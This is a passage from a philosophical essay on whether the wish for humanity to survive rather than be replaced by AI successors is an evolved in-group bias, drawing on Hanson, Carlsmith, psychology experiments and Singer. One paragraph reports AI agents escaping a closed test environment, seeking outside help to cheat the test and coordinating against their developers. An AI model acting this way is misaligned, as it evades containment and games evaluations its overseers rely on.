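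If he is right that most people care little about the species, a strong preference for human survival looks less like a universal instinct than something a few people acquire from arguments about the long-term future. But his imagined choice is a poor test of how much people care about the species, because the utopia also spares living people a great deal of suffering. Someone strongly attached to humanity might still choose it.

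### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's case in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI risk fear future AIs more than future humans, because they think AIs are likelier to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to pursue ends that would leave the future almost worthless.

2. In fact AIs are no likelier than future humans to do any of this.

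3. The greater fear is therefore an arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

Carlsmith thinks everything depends on step 2. If AIs really are more likely to kill people, then people have a good reason to fear them more, and group feeling isn't needed to explain the fear. He imagines a man called Bob who, unlike most people, likes to murder. If Bob gains a lot of power, parents are right to hold their babies close. People have often mistaken harmless strangers for Bob, and Carlsmith wants them to be very wary of doing it again, but he insists that "not all fear is hatred". He adds that the most committed pessimists, such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and do not mind that AIs are made of silicon.

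Hanson supports step 2 partly by arguing that AIs will resemble humans. He says companies will design them to fill roles humans now fill, and laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because an AI that fits smoothly into the economy may not have human-like values, and the law may not protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson on a different point, arguing that AIs might not unite against humans. Clever people could in principle band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group.

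Hanson also argues that future humans will differ from us more than people expect. In *ai fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he claims that human cultures are very malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, which will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our human descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, even without AI. In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), he observes that descendants have always become more powerful than their ancestors and changed their values, often against their ancestors' wishes, yet the ancestors typically made great sacrifices for them.

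Suppose Hanson is right, and human values would drift until our descendants made a world we would find worthless even on reflection. Carlsmith points out that people who care about the future would then have a reason to worry about future humans too, but no reason to stop worrying about AIs.

Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make our values more Greek. Carlsmith does not think this settles much, because almost any creature, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that nobody had given it different values. He would rather ask whether the Greeks would have approved of our values on reflection. Aristotle, for example, might have come to see that slavery was wrong, and then he would have been glad that nobody had preserved his opinion of it. But Hanson denies that reason has had much to do with how values change, so he cannot say that reflection would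 have led the Greeks to approve. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling the values of later generations, and he credits Hanson with noticing that the same unease should apply to controlling the values of AIs.

### Evidence about the danger

Even if evolution explains the fear of AI successors, there may be other evidence that they are dangerous. Suppose someone who sets their fear aside has a 10% credence that AIs are dangerous, in the sense of being much likelier than humans to kill people. They then see AIs behave in a way that is three times as likely if AIs are dangerous as if they are not. Their credence should rise to (3 × 0.1) / (3 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 25%. The evolutionary explanation doesn't affect this increase unless fear has also distorted how they interpret the behaviour.

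In the Quillette essay, Hanson reassured readers that most AIs were tools that did particular tasks on instruction, and that developers closely monitored and tested the more independent ones. In the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, a group of AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and searched the internet for help with the test. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk tells Kaplan, an AI expert who lectures at Stanford, that the agents also coordinated in real time. The incident weakens Hanson's reassurance about monitoring and shows that AIs can act together against their developers' intentions. However, cheating on a test is far less serious than killing everyone, and humans cheat too.

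Kaplan remains unworried about extinction, which he considers about as likely as an attack by aliens. He thinks people have absorbed the fear from films and science fiction. This causal premise competes with Hanson's. If the fear comes from films, it may owe little to instincts about rival tribes, although such instincts could help explain why the films are popular.

Hanson returned to the subject in *Beware Othering AIs* (2026), two months after the incident. He writes that many people treat AIs as barbarians who will kill us unless we enslave them completely, and that defenders of American slavery made the same prediction about freed slaves. He would rather treat AIs like children, who need discipline while young and can later be free. The slaveholders' prediction was false, as he says, but that shows only that such fears can be wrong. A commenter points out that children cannot become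 unimaginably cleverer than their parents.

Someone can also see AIs as descendants and still fear them. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there is a significant chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, but also that it might preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity and be a worthy descendant. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), James Hughes welcomes only successors who are humans that gradually enhance themselves. The bioethicist Nick Agar had argued against radically enhanced humans on the grounds that nothing obliges us to create beings who will replace or govern us. Hughes applies this argument to "completely alien machine minds" instead. Hanson would deny that the machines will be so alien, so the dispute is again about step 2.

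### Which attitudes the argument reaches

Much of this dispute is about danger, and so concerns attitude (c), that no one should kill or displace the people now alive. Hanson's argument discredits at most the belief that AIs are likely to do this, not the attitude itself. He also does not debunk attitude (d), that beings with human values should shape the future. He predicts that AIs will inherit laughter, love and liberty, which is what people who hold (d) want.

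Two attitudes still apply in the case of painless replacement: (a) that human interests count for more, and (b) that the existence of humanity is good in itself. An argument about fear does not undermine either one, because nobody in that case has anything to fear. Someone may calmly regret the end of humanity while expecting the AI successors to be gentle and happy. Hanson can explain this regret only by his claim about factions, that people favour humans over AIs out of an over-generalised loyalty to whoever resembles them. To support that claim, he needs evidence that people treat humanity as their own group, as they do a nation or a religion.

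## Whether the preference is an evolved in-group bias

The causal premise combines three claims: people favour their own group, this favouritism evolved, and it makes them prefer humans to AI successors. Psychologists know a great deal about the favouritism, less about where it came from, and less still about whether it extends to humanity as a whole.

### Loyalty to arbitrary groups

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour a group. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), which he wrote with three colleagues, describes two experiments with schoolboys from a suburb of Bristol. In the first, 64 boys aged 14 and 15 estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. The experimenters then assigned the boys to groups at random, but told each boy that his group reflected his estimates, for example that it was made up of boys who guessed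 too high. In the second, 48 boys were put in groups supposedly based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give any money to himself.

Most boys gave more to members of their own group. They also cared about staying ahead. One set of options ran from 19 points for a boy in their own group and 25 for a boy in the other, down to 7 and 1. A boy who only wanted his own group to get as many points as possible would have chosen 19 and 25. The boys tended to choose something in between, which gave their own group fewer points but kept it from falling behind.

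Michael Billig and Tajfel tested whether the boys favoured their own group because they took its members to be like themselves. In *Social categorization and similarity in intergroup behaviour* (1973), they told some boys that chance had decided the groups. They told others which boys shared their taste in paintings, but did not mention groups. The boys in the random groups still favoured their own, and belonging to the same group had a larger effect than sharing a taste.

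That result is awkward for Hanson, who thinks people over-generalise a habit of supporting whoever resembles them. If group membership matters more than resemblance, people could come to favour AIs they see as colleagues over humans they see as rivals.

The experiments show that people readily take sides, but not that this tendency is inborn. A 14-year-old boy in Bristol had already spent years supporting school teams, and he may have thought the experimenters wanted him to compete.

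Other evidence makes an inborn element likely. Bias in favour of one's own ethnic group appears in children at around age three, seems to need no explicit teaching, and exists across cultures. Buchanan and Powell review this evidence in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* and consider it strongly suggestive of some genetic basis, but not proof. They go on to argue that evolution explains much less of modern morality than many people think. They also note that hostility to outsiders varies between cultures more than favouritism towards insiders does. A person could therefore be loyal to humanity without disliking AIs.

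### Why selection does not favour the good of the species

Natural selection generally spreads a trait when the individuals who carry it leave more offspring than those who don't. A trait that helps the whole species helps both groups equally, so selection would not generally favor a desire for the species to survive just because that desire helped prevent extinction.

Suppose that members of a species have one surviving child each on average, and that a fraction p of them carry a trait that makes them work for the good of the species. Their work raises everyone's number of children by bp, where b is the benefit if all of them do it, and it costs each carrier c children. Then:

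Children of a non-carrier = 1 + bp

Children of a carrier = 1 + bp − c

Carriers always have c fewer children than non-carriers, however large b is, so the trait will become rarer even if the species would die out without it.

Loyalty to a smaller group can do better, because groups compete. Take two groups of 100 people, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20, and suppose that helpers benefit only their own group. Let b be 1 and c be 0.1. In the first group, helpers have 1.7 children each and the others have 1.8. In the second, helpers have 1.1 and the others 1.2. The helpers' share falls within both groups, from 80% to about 79% in the first and from 20% to about 19% in the second. But the group with more helpers grows faster, so the next generation contains 158 helpers among 290 people, and their share of the whole population rises from 50% to about 54%.

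Selection between groups can favor helping only if groups differ in how helpful their members are and the more helpful groups displace the rest. If all humanity is a single group, helpers become less common within it. Species do compete and die out, but this happens so rarely compared with the births and deaths of individuals that selection between species is usually too weak to overcome selection within them.

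Many theorists think selection between groups shaped human morality. In the standard account that Buchanan and Powell describe, human ancestors began hunting large, dangerous animals with wooden spears about 400,000 years ago. Nobody would keep joining such hunts if one dominant male took all the meat, so groups that enforced fair shares did better. But punishing others put the punishers at a disadvantage. In the mathematical models, selection between groups is strong enough to outweigh this disadvantage only when groups fight often and the losers are killed, scattered or absorbed. Under such conditions, generosity to outsiders would have been a handicap.

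The history behind this account is disputed. Archaeologists have found no skeletons with embedded spear points from the period when morality is thought to have emerged, and the anthropologist Raymond Kelly argues that real warfare began only with farming. But if the account is right, the process that made people loyal to their band also made them wary of most other humans, so it could not have been selecting for concern about humanity.

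A wish for humanity to survive would then be a by-product, a side effect of a trait that evolved for another reason. That does not make it any more reliable, since a side effect of tribal loyalty has no obvious connection with the truth about what is valuable. But it does leave part of the preference unexplained, because evolution could supply the loyalty while something else led people to count seven or eight billion strangers as their own group. If good reasons led them to do so, the evolutionary story would not by itself discredit the preference, because a cause that does not track the truth discredits a belief only when it leaves no role for a process that does.

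Selection might have favoured a cruder habit of putting humans before animals, one that involves no concern for the species. A simple rule of saving the human rather than the animal would usually have helped relatives, or companions who might return the favour, because they would have been most of the people an early human had a chance to rescue. But such a rule would apply only to particular humans in danger, and would not give anyone a reason to care whether humans exist in a thousand years.

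### Humans, chimpanzees and aliens

People could put humans before animals because humans are more intelligent, rather than because they are human. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues ran six studies to separate these explanations, with 2,217 American participants recruited online (*Humans first*, 2022).

In one study, 250 people read about scientists testing chimpanzees alongside humans with severe mental impairments. The researchers told them that certain chimpanzees and humans had the same abilities and that all of them could suffer equally. Participants then imagined two individuals with a deadly disease and enough medicine for only one. Most chose the human even when the chimpanzee was more capable. In another study, 253 people considered chimpanzees whose intelligence scientists had raised to human levels or beyond.

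A further study, with 559 people, tested a common philosophical defence of human priority, which holds that individuals get a moral standing from what is normal for their species. Some participants read about Atlans, an imaginary extraterrestrial species that typically has language, culture and politics. Others read that Atlans typically have the minds of monkeys, and a third group read about monkeys instead. Participants treated Atlans much the same whichever description they had read, so the study did not support the defence.

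The percentages in these studies were as follows:

| Whom to save | Human | Either | Non-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired human or more capable chimpanzee | 66.0 | 20.4 | 13.6 |
| Human or equally capable enhanced chimpanzee | 70.0 | 26.9 | 3.1 |
| Human or more capable enhanced chimpanzee | 53.3 | 17.8 | 28.9 |
| Human or monkey | 85.3 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Human or Atlan, from an advanced species | 55.1 | 36.4 | 8.6 |

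The figures in the last two rows are averages across humans and non-humans of differing ability. Intelligence clearly mattered to participants, but it can't explain why so many chose a human over a more intelligent chimpanzee. Caviola and colleagues conclude that the main reason is species membership itself. This supports the claim that many people hold attitude (a), that a human's interests count for more than the comparable interests of a non-human.

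The Atlans, aliens with minds like ours, are the nearest stand-in for AI successors, and the preference for humans over them was much weaker. Although 55.1% of participants chose the human, this was not a statistically reliable majority. When the Atlan was mentally advanced and the human was not, the average participant was indifferent. The bias may also be weaker against conscious machines, though people could react differently to a being that someone had built.

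Part of the gap may come from prejudice against animals. In another of the studies, with 249 people, 57% would harm a monkey to help a human, but only 35.1% would harm an Atlan. Participants rated the two as about equally intelligent and equally similar to humans, but thought the monkey was much more of an animal. The researchers regard this finding as exploratory. If it is right, some of what looks like favouritism towards humans is prejudice against animals, which would not apply to AI successors.

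### Loyalty or rank

In-group bias explains loyalty to humans much more naturally than it explains the belief that humans rank higher. Caviola and colleagues distinguished the two by varying who did the rescuing. People who favor humans out of loyalty should think that an Atlan may save another Atlan before a human, while people who believe that humans rank higher should think that even an Atlan ought to save the human.

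The study's 214 participants considered cases in which all the individuals had equally advanced minds. When a human had to choose between saving a human and an Atlan, 55.8% thought the human should save the human, and nearly all the others would have flipped a coin. When an Atlan had to make the same choice, 40.1% thought it should save the Atlan, 46.3% would have it flip a coin, and 13.6% thought it should save the human. When a human had to choose between an Atlan and a member of a third species, the Bredlans, 95.2% recommended flipping a coin.

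These answers look mostly like loyalty combined with fairness. Many people thought that each species may look after its own, and almost nobody ranked one alien species above another. But participants were more willing to let humans favour humans than to let Atlans favour Atlans, which suggests that a minority thought humans more valuable regardless of who was choosing. Judgements about chimpanzees showed a similar asymmetry. In a study of 394 people who had to pick one side, 79% said a human should feed trapped humans before equally able chimpanzees, while 60% said a chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees first.

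The researchers expected religious people to be more likely to rank humans higher, since some religions give humanity a special place, but they found no such link. That counts against religion as an explanation of the attitude, though not against other cultural explanations.

Caviola and colleagues suggest an evolutionary explanation. Ancestral groups were far smaller than humanity, but when somebody has to choose between a human and an animal, the resemblance between humans becomes obvious and the gap between the groups is wide. People might then extend their ordinary favouritism to the human. They might also let other species favour their own in order to seem fair, because a reputation for fairness attracts partners. The researchers call this account "inevitably speculative" and say that little evidence bears on it directly. Their six studies measured what American adults think but did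 not test this account, and a cultural explanation could fit the same answers.

Prejudice among humans provides less direct evidence. In *The moral standing of animals* (2019), Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber developed a questionnaire that measures speciesism by asking how far people agree with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". Across five studies, scores were stable over several weeks and predicted how people treated animals. People who scored high also tended to score higher on measures of racism, sexism and homophobia, and to be more comfortable with some groups dominating others.

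If these attitudes share a root, in-group bias is an obvious candidate, and Jaquet uses evidence of this kind to argue that speciesism is a form of tribalism. But a correlation between prejudices does not show what causes them. Parents who teach their children that some people are inferior may also teach them that animals are. A preference for hierarchy could also produce all of these attitudes, and it differs from in-group bias because members of a low-ranking group can accept their own inferiority. Finally, the questionnaire is about animals, and people with a low regard for animals need not have a low regard for machines.

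### Children and the boundary of the group

If putting humans first were inborn, one might expect to see it early in life. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) compared 207 American children aged five to nine with 222 adults. Participants imagined two sinking boats, one holding between one and a hundred people and the other between one and a hundred dogs or pigs. They chose which boat to save or said they could not decide.

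Almost all the adults chose to save one person rather than a hundred dogs, while 71% of the children chose the dogs. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and although they cared less about pigs, most saved ten pigs rather than one person. The children might have chosen out of fondness for animals rather than moral judgement, so the researchers asked 61 other children and 64 adults what Mr. X, a man who always does the right thing, would do. The children again put humans first less often than the adults did.

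Perhaps children just care less about intelligence than adults do. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested this with a story about a magical snowfall that made some humans and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. The participants were 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. In both countries, children were less likely than adults to put the human first, even when the human and the monkey were equally clever. In the American sample, the difference was statistically reliable in every pairing except that of a less clever person with a very clever monkey.

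Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn the belief in human superiority from society, perhaps as they discover how many ways humans use animals. In a comment quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, they suggest that strong speciesism might be less common in cultures where more people are vegetarian and teenagers have more friendly contact with animals. Samples from two Western countries cannot confirm this prediction.

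A preference for humans that appears late in childhood isn't necessarily learned. It could be an evolved trait that strengthens with age, as beard growth does, and even young children show it weakly. The comparison with ethnic bias is better evidence of learning. If children begin to favour their own ethnic group at around three, and speciesism were the same bias applied to a larger group, five-year-olds should show it clearly. That they show it only weakly suggests that young children don't yet see dogs and pigs as outsiders. Evolution may make children ready to favour an in-group, but they have to learn who belongs to it.

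Biological resemblance does not seem to determine who counts as part of the in-group either. Paruzel-Czachura (2024) reports that both children and adults favoured humans over chimpanzees more strongly than over dogs. Chimpanzees are much more closely related to humans than dogs are, and look more like them, but dogs live in people's homes. If companionship counts for more than kinship or resemblance, people who grow up with friendly AIs may not see those AIs as an out-group.

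A learned preference could still come from another off-track process. For example, people might come to think that animals matter less because eating them is convenient, and a critic could build a debunking argument on that. But the argument would not be evolutionary, and it would not obviously extend to AI successors, since that motive doesn't apply to them.

### How bad people think extinction would be

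In the experiments on animals, participants chose which of two individuals to save. Their choices are evidence about attitude (a), but tell us almost nothing about attitude (b), that the continued existence of humanity is good in itself. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) is more relevant to (b). Its experiments, by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction.

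Most participants thought extinction would be bad and that people should try to prevent it. To test whether participants thought it would be uniquely bad, the researchers adapted a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and everyone dead. Someone who only counts deaths should choose the first difference, which involves four times as many deaths as the second. But because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members, someone who cares a great deal about its existence, or about all the people who might live in the future, should choose the second.

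Only about 23% of the American participants thought the second difference greater. When the researchers replaced humans with zebras, the figure rose to about 44%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a strong tribal attachment to the survival of their own species, since participants were almost twice as likely to treat the end of the species as the special loss when the species was zebras. The likely explanation is that people think of zebras as a kind of animal that the world might lose, but of humans as individuals who would die, and that the horror of billions of deaths keeps them from giving much thought to there being no more people.

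In another version, the catastrophe killed nobody but made either 80% of people or everyone unable to have children. About 47% of participants now thought the step from 80% to everyone made the greater difference. Of the experiments, this version is closest to the painless replacement described earlier, in which people freely stop having children. It suggests that many people see a loss in the end of humanity even when nobody is killed, although more than half did not think it the greater loss.

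Those who did see it as the greater loss did not necessarily hold (b). They may have been thinking of the good lives that would never be lived. In another version, the researchers said that survivors would go on to build a civilisation far better than today's, and about 77% thought extinction uniquely bad. In the notation of the painless replacement case, a better future increases H, the well-being a human future would contain, but not V, the value that believers in (b) place on the existence of humanity. Many participants therefore seem to have been responding to H. A person who cares only about H would be satisfied with AI successors whose lives were equally good.

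None of the versions included AI successors, so extinction meant an empty world. The answers therefore cannot show how many people would still regret the end of humanity if successors lived on. They do show that concern for individuals accounts for much of what people say about extinction. That concern is closer to attitude (c), the objection to killing or displacing living people, which the debunking argument does not apply to.

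### Concern for everyone

The causal premise also has a rival, on which concern for humanity is something people achieved by going beyond tribal loyalty. Buchanan and Powell defend a view of this kind. They list four features of modern morality that natural selection does not seem to explain:

- Many people think that cruelty wrongs the animals themselves, and they accept costly laws against it.
- Many hold that a moral rule cannot apply differently to people just because of their race, sex or religion.
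- Human rights law gives everyone a claim to decent treatment, whatever group they belong to.
- People accept duties to those who can neither help nor threaten them, such as the severely disabled.

Moral concern for animals and enemies would have put a group at a disadvantage in the ancestral environment. A band that refused to exploit animals would have gone without meat and hides, and one that gave its enemies rights in wartime would have been at a disadvantage against a band that did not. Inclusion doesn't always benefit those who practice it today, either. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests that it has become prudent to include the poor and oppressed, because they now have the means to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell reply that exploited people often can't retaliate, and that animals never can.

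Buchanan and Powell credit reasoning with part of the expansion of moral concern to outsiders. People notice that they apply a rule to some people and not to others, find no relevant difference, and change the rule. But reasoning is far older than human rights, and it has also helped people invent excuses for slavery, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Something must determine when people reason well about outsiders. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), Buchanan and Powell propose that humans evolved a flexible response. People who grow up among signs that outsiders are a threat develop a narrow morality, and people who grow up in safety can develop a broad one. They later describe broad morality as a luxury good, which spreads and lasts only where conditions are favourable.

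On this view, evolution explains why people can be tribal, but not why many now care about all humans. A person who wants humanity to survive cares about billions of strangers whom a tribal instinct would exclude. The causal premise would then be wrong, because the preference would come from the part of morality that developed beyond tribalism.

The reply is that people can widen a boundary without giving it up. A nationalist who stops caring which village someone comes from has overcome one loyalty by adopting a larger one, and "humanity" may just be the largest group so far. The reasons Buchanan and Powell find behind human rights also challenge the boundary around humanity. Some theorists base those rights on a capacity to give and respond to reasons, and AI successors could have that capacity. A person who included foreigners on this basis would need a different basis for excluding those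 successors.

The history of human rights also concerns individual people more than the species. It can explain why someone thinks every human being matters, but a person can believe that without thinking there must always be human beings. So it does little to explain (b), except by making the idea of humanity as a single community more familiar.

The theory about threats supports part of Hanson's account. If people become more exclusive when they sense danger from outsiders, then news of powerful and uncontrolled AIs could make them more attached to their own kind, as he suspects. But the theory also implies that this attachment should weaken among people who feel safe, so it is a poor explanation of regret in the painless case.

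### Reactions to machines

Hanson assumes that AIs trigger people's instincts about rival tribes. Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, argue that AI fits no evolved category. The human mind quickly sorts things into kinds such as tools, animals and people, and reacts to each kind differently. Nothing in the ancestral environment was made of lifeless material and behaved as if it were alive, so people sort robots by how they look and treat the same technology as a tool, a pet, a toy or a child.

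Many people feel sorry for a robot dog when they see someone kick it, but not for a keyboard when someone bangs on it. Elderly people stroke and confide in Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal. The review that gives these examples reports no new experiments, assumes that AIs are not conscious, and appeared before people began holding long conversations with chatbots. But the examples show that machines can provoke evolved reactions other than fear of a rival, including the ones people have to a companion. A designer could presumably turn that fear into affection by giving the machine large eyes. If so, an instinctive welcome for AI successors deserves no more trust than an instinctive fear of them.

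A direct test of the causal premise would vary who succeeds humanity. Participants would read about several futures in which humanity ends painlessly and is succeeded by Atlans, enhanced chimpanzees, humans with altered genes, or AIs, with equal well-being in each. If in-group bias explains the preference for human survival, participants should regret humanity's end less when they see, or are led to see, the successors as part of their own group. If people think humanity is valuable in the way a species of zebra is, their regret should be about the same whoever the successors are. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

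### What the evidence supports for each attitude

For attitude (a), the causal premise is plausible but unproven. Many adults put humans before animals of equal or greater ability, and their willingness to let other species favor their own kind looks like the partiality people show to families and countries. In-group bias of some kind probably has an evolved basis. It is less clear that people evolved to treat the human species as their in-group, because young children do not draw the line where adults do, and the preference for humans is much weaker when the alternative is an intelligent alien. The best-supported account is that people inherit a tendency to take sides and learn from those around them to treat humans as one side. The view of the minority who think that humans outrank everyone else, whoever is choosing, needs a further explanation.

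There is much less evidence that attitude (b) is an evolved in-group bias. Selection would not have favoured concern for the species, the experiments with animals do not measure it, and the experiments on extinction suggest that most people think first of the individuals who would die. People were also more likely to see the end of the species as the greater loss when the species was zebras, and loyalty to humanity would predict the opposite. Someone who thinks the universe would be poorer without humans may have the same sort of attitude to zebras, coral reefs or the music of Bach, and these experiments do not show that it comes from tribalism.

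This difference affects how much confidence a believer in (b) should lose. In the earlier calculation, a 50% chance that evolution explains the intuition that human continuation has special worth lowered a person's credence from 0.75 to 0.6. If the evidence justifies only a 20% chance, the probability of having the intuition when human continuation has no special worth is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42, and the person's credence falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.21), or about 0.68. The 20% figure is only illustrative, and a successful experiment on replacement could raise or lower it.

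## Evolutionary arguments against partiality, from family to species

Even if in-group bias evolved, it doesn't follow that every belief it produces is unjustified, so a critic of the preference for human survival must also explain why favouring one's own is a bad guide to what matters. Peter Singer and others have tried to explain this since 2005, first for partiality towards oneself and one's relatives, and later for partiality towards the human species.

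### Singer on evolved and rational intuitions

Philosophers often test a moral theory by comparing its verdicts with their intuitions. Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, often fails such tests. For example, it seems to require a sheriff to frame an innocent man if this would stop a mob from lynching six other innocent people. Singer (2005) replies in *Ethics and Intuitions* that many intuitions deserve no weight in these tests because they are left over from human evolution.

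Singer begins with the family. In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that a man loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins, and his cousins more than strangers, and that people's ideas of duty follow the same order. Hume could not explain this order. Singer's explanation is that closer relatives share more genes, so genes that make an animal care most about its closest relatives tend to spread. Loyalty to friends has a similar explanation. Monkeys pick parasites off one another, and they are likely to attack or shun a monkey that does not return the favour. Singer thinks that human ideas of fairness, loyalty and deserved punishment grew out of exchanges like these.

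Unlike Hanson, Singer does not treat evolution as a guide to what is good. He denies that "more evolved" means better, and says that explaining why people feel duties to their kin does not justify those duties.

His main example involves strangers. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is right to throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one. But most think it is wrong to stop the trolley by pushing a very large stranger off a footbridge, although this too would kill one and save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the case involved violence at close quarters, and the few people who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer.

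Singer's explanation is that for most of human evolution people could kill only at close quarters, so they developed a strong emotional reaction against killing that way. Nobody could kill by throwing a railway switch until a century or two ago. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago, so he sees no point in looking for a principle that justifies both intuitions.

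As Singer says, Greene's results were preliminary. A slower answer is also not always a better one, since people can reason for a long time and still reach a foolish conclusion. Singer's argument depends more on his claim that the difference between the two cases is morally irrelevant, which is a moral judgement that brain scans cannot establish.

Singer needs some moral judgements to withstand debunking, or he would have no basis for utilitarianism. He suggests that we know by rational intuition that five deaths are worse than one, and compares this to Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, which holds that one individual's good matters no more than another's. He does not think this judgement evolved, because he agrees with Hume that people have no natural love of mankind as such. He admits that separating rational intuitions from evolved ones is "a large and difficult task".

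### Three conditions for trusting an intuition

Singer took up that task with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, a philosopher at the University of Łódź in Poland. An intuition deserves trust, according to de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, if it meets three conditions:

1. Self-evidence: careful reflection leads to the conviction that it is self-evident.
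2. Agreement: other careful thinkers have independently reached the same view.
3. No debunking explanation: there is no plausible explanation of the intuition as the result of evolution or some other off-track process.

They use these conditions to address a problem that Sidgwick could not solve. He thought that reason supports universal benevolence, but it seemed to him just as rational for people to aim only at their own good, a principle known as rational egoism. The two principles may conflict, for example when a rich person could save many lives by giving away most of their money, and Sidgwick found no rational way to choose between them.

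De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that the belief that people should put themselves and their kin first fails the condition about debunking explanations, because evolution would have led people to hold it whether or not it was true. They think that universal benevolence meets the condition because acting on it would have hindered reproduction. Someone who gave strangers' children as much food as their own would probably have left fewer descendants than a neighbour who fed their own children first.

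If selection did not favour universal benevolence, something else must explain why anyone believes in it. Their answer is that the belief is a by-product of reason. Reasoning helped our ancestors solve problems that threatened their survival, and it also lets people do advanced physics and mathematics, which were of no use to those ancestors. They suggest that the ability to reason "comes as a package" that selection could not easily split. People who could reason well enough to survive could then also grasp moral truths, even when doing so harmed their reproductive success.

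Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, objects that a belief does not become more reliable just because evolution did not directly produce it. If belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of reasoning, that already explains why people hold it, whether or not it is true. The idea of a package shows how people could have acquired an ability to grasp moral truths, but not that they did.

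De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that this condition only screens out suspect intuitions, and that self-evidence and agreement provide the positive support. But universal benevolence does not clearly do better than partiality on either of those conditions. Sidgwick thought it "certainly not" self-evident that people owe more to their own children than to others whose happiness depends equally on them. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, finds this claim remarkable and suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that a strong feeling that we owe more to our own children does not show that we do. Crisp agrees, but points out that a strong feeling in favour of universal benevolence does not show that it is correct either.

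They cite leading thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence of agreement. Crisp doubts that these thinkers had the same principle in mind, because their traditions mostly tie kindness to social roles and to reciprocity. An egoist could cite the same traditions, since many of them allow or even require some self-love. Crisp now thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement when equally competent people disagree with them. If he is right, disagreement is a reason to doubt universal benevolence as well as partiality.

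### Why egoism is the wrong target

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer aim at the wrong principle. Three principles are easy to confuse here:

- Rational egoism: people have reason to promote only their own good.
- Priority for self and kin: people have more reason to promote their own good and that of their relatives than the good of others.
- Universal benevolence: people have equal reason to promote everyone's good.

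All three principles give people some reason to look after themselves. This includes universal benevolence, because a person's own good is part of everyone's good. An evolutionary explanation of why people care about themselves therefore does not favour universal benevolence over egoism. But Kahane thinks evolution plausibly explains why people give priority to themselves and their kin.

A rule from the biologist William Hamilton makes this clearer. Genes for helping a relative tend to spread when

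rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative (both measured in expected offspring), and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. Suppose that helping costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3. Helping a sister pays, since 1/2 × 3 is 1.5, but helping a cousin does not, since 1/8 × 3 is about 0.4. An egoist with no interest in the welfare of others would help neither, and a believer in universal benevolence would help both. Selection favours someone who helps the sister but not the cousin.

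Kahane adds that pure egoists would have done badly in the small, tightly knit communities of our ancestors. He thinks evolution is more likely to explain why most people reject egoism than why anyone accepts it.

This objection undermines their solution to Sidgwick's problem. If universal benevolence escapes suspicion because it would have hindered reproduction, then egoism should escape for the same reason. Crisp concludes that egoism can resist this kind of debunking at least as well as universal benevolence can.

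Crisp has nevertheless become more doubtful about egoism. He imagines visiting two planets inhabited by rational beings. On one, they sacrifice something valuable for no reason. On the other, they give no special weight to their own good. The beings on the first planet seem to him more open to a charge of irrationality. He thinks value is a more secure basis for a rational judgement than whose good is at stake. This gives him a reason to doubt egoism that does not depend on how belief in it evolved.

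De Lazari-Radek and Singer could accept Kahane's correction and aim their argument at priority for self and kin. But this would do little to debunk partiality towards humanity, whose origin needs a different explanation. Relatedness (r) is close to zero for most pairs of people, so selection for helping relatives would leave a person indifferent to nearly all other humans.

### Jaquet's argument from tribalism

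François Jaquet's explanation is tribalism, his name for in-group bias. His target is attitude (a), that a human's interests count for more than the like interests of a non-human. In one of Jaquet's examples, a nap would do Kate the cat exactly as much good as a bath would do Hugh the human, and a speciesist gives more weight to Hugh's bath. Jaquet argues as follows:

1. Tribalism strongly influences the belief that human interests matter more.
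2. Tribalism evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth.
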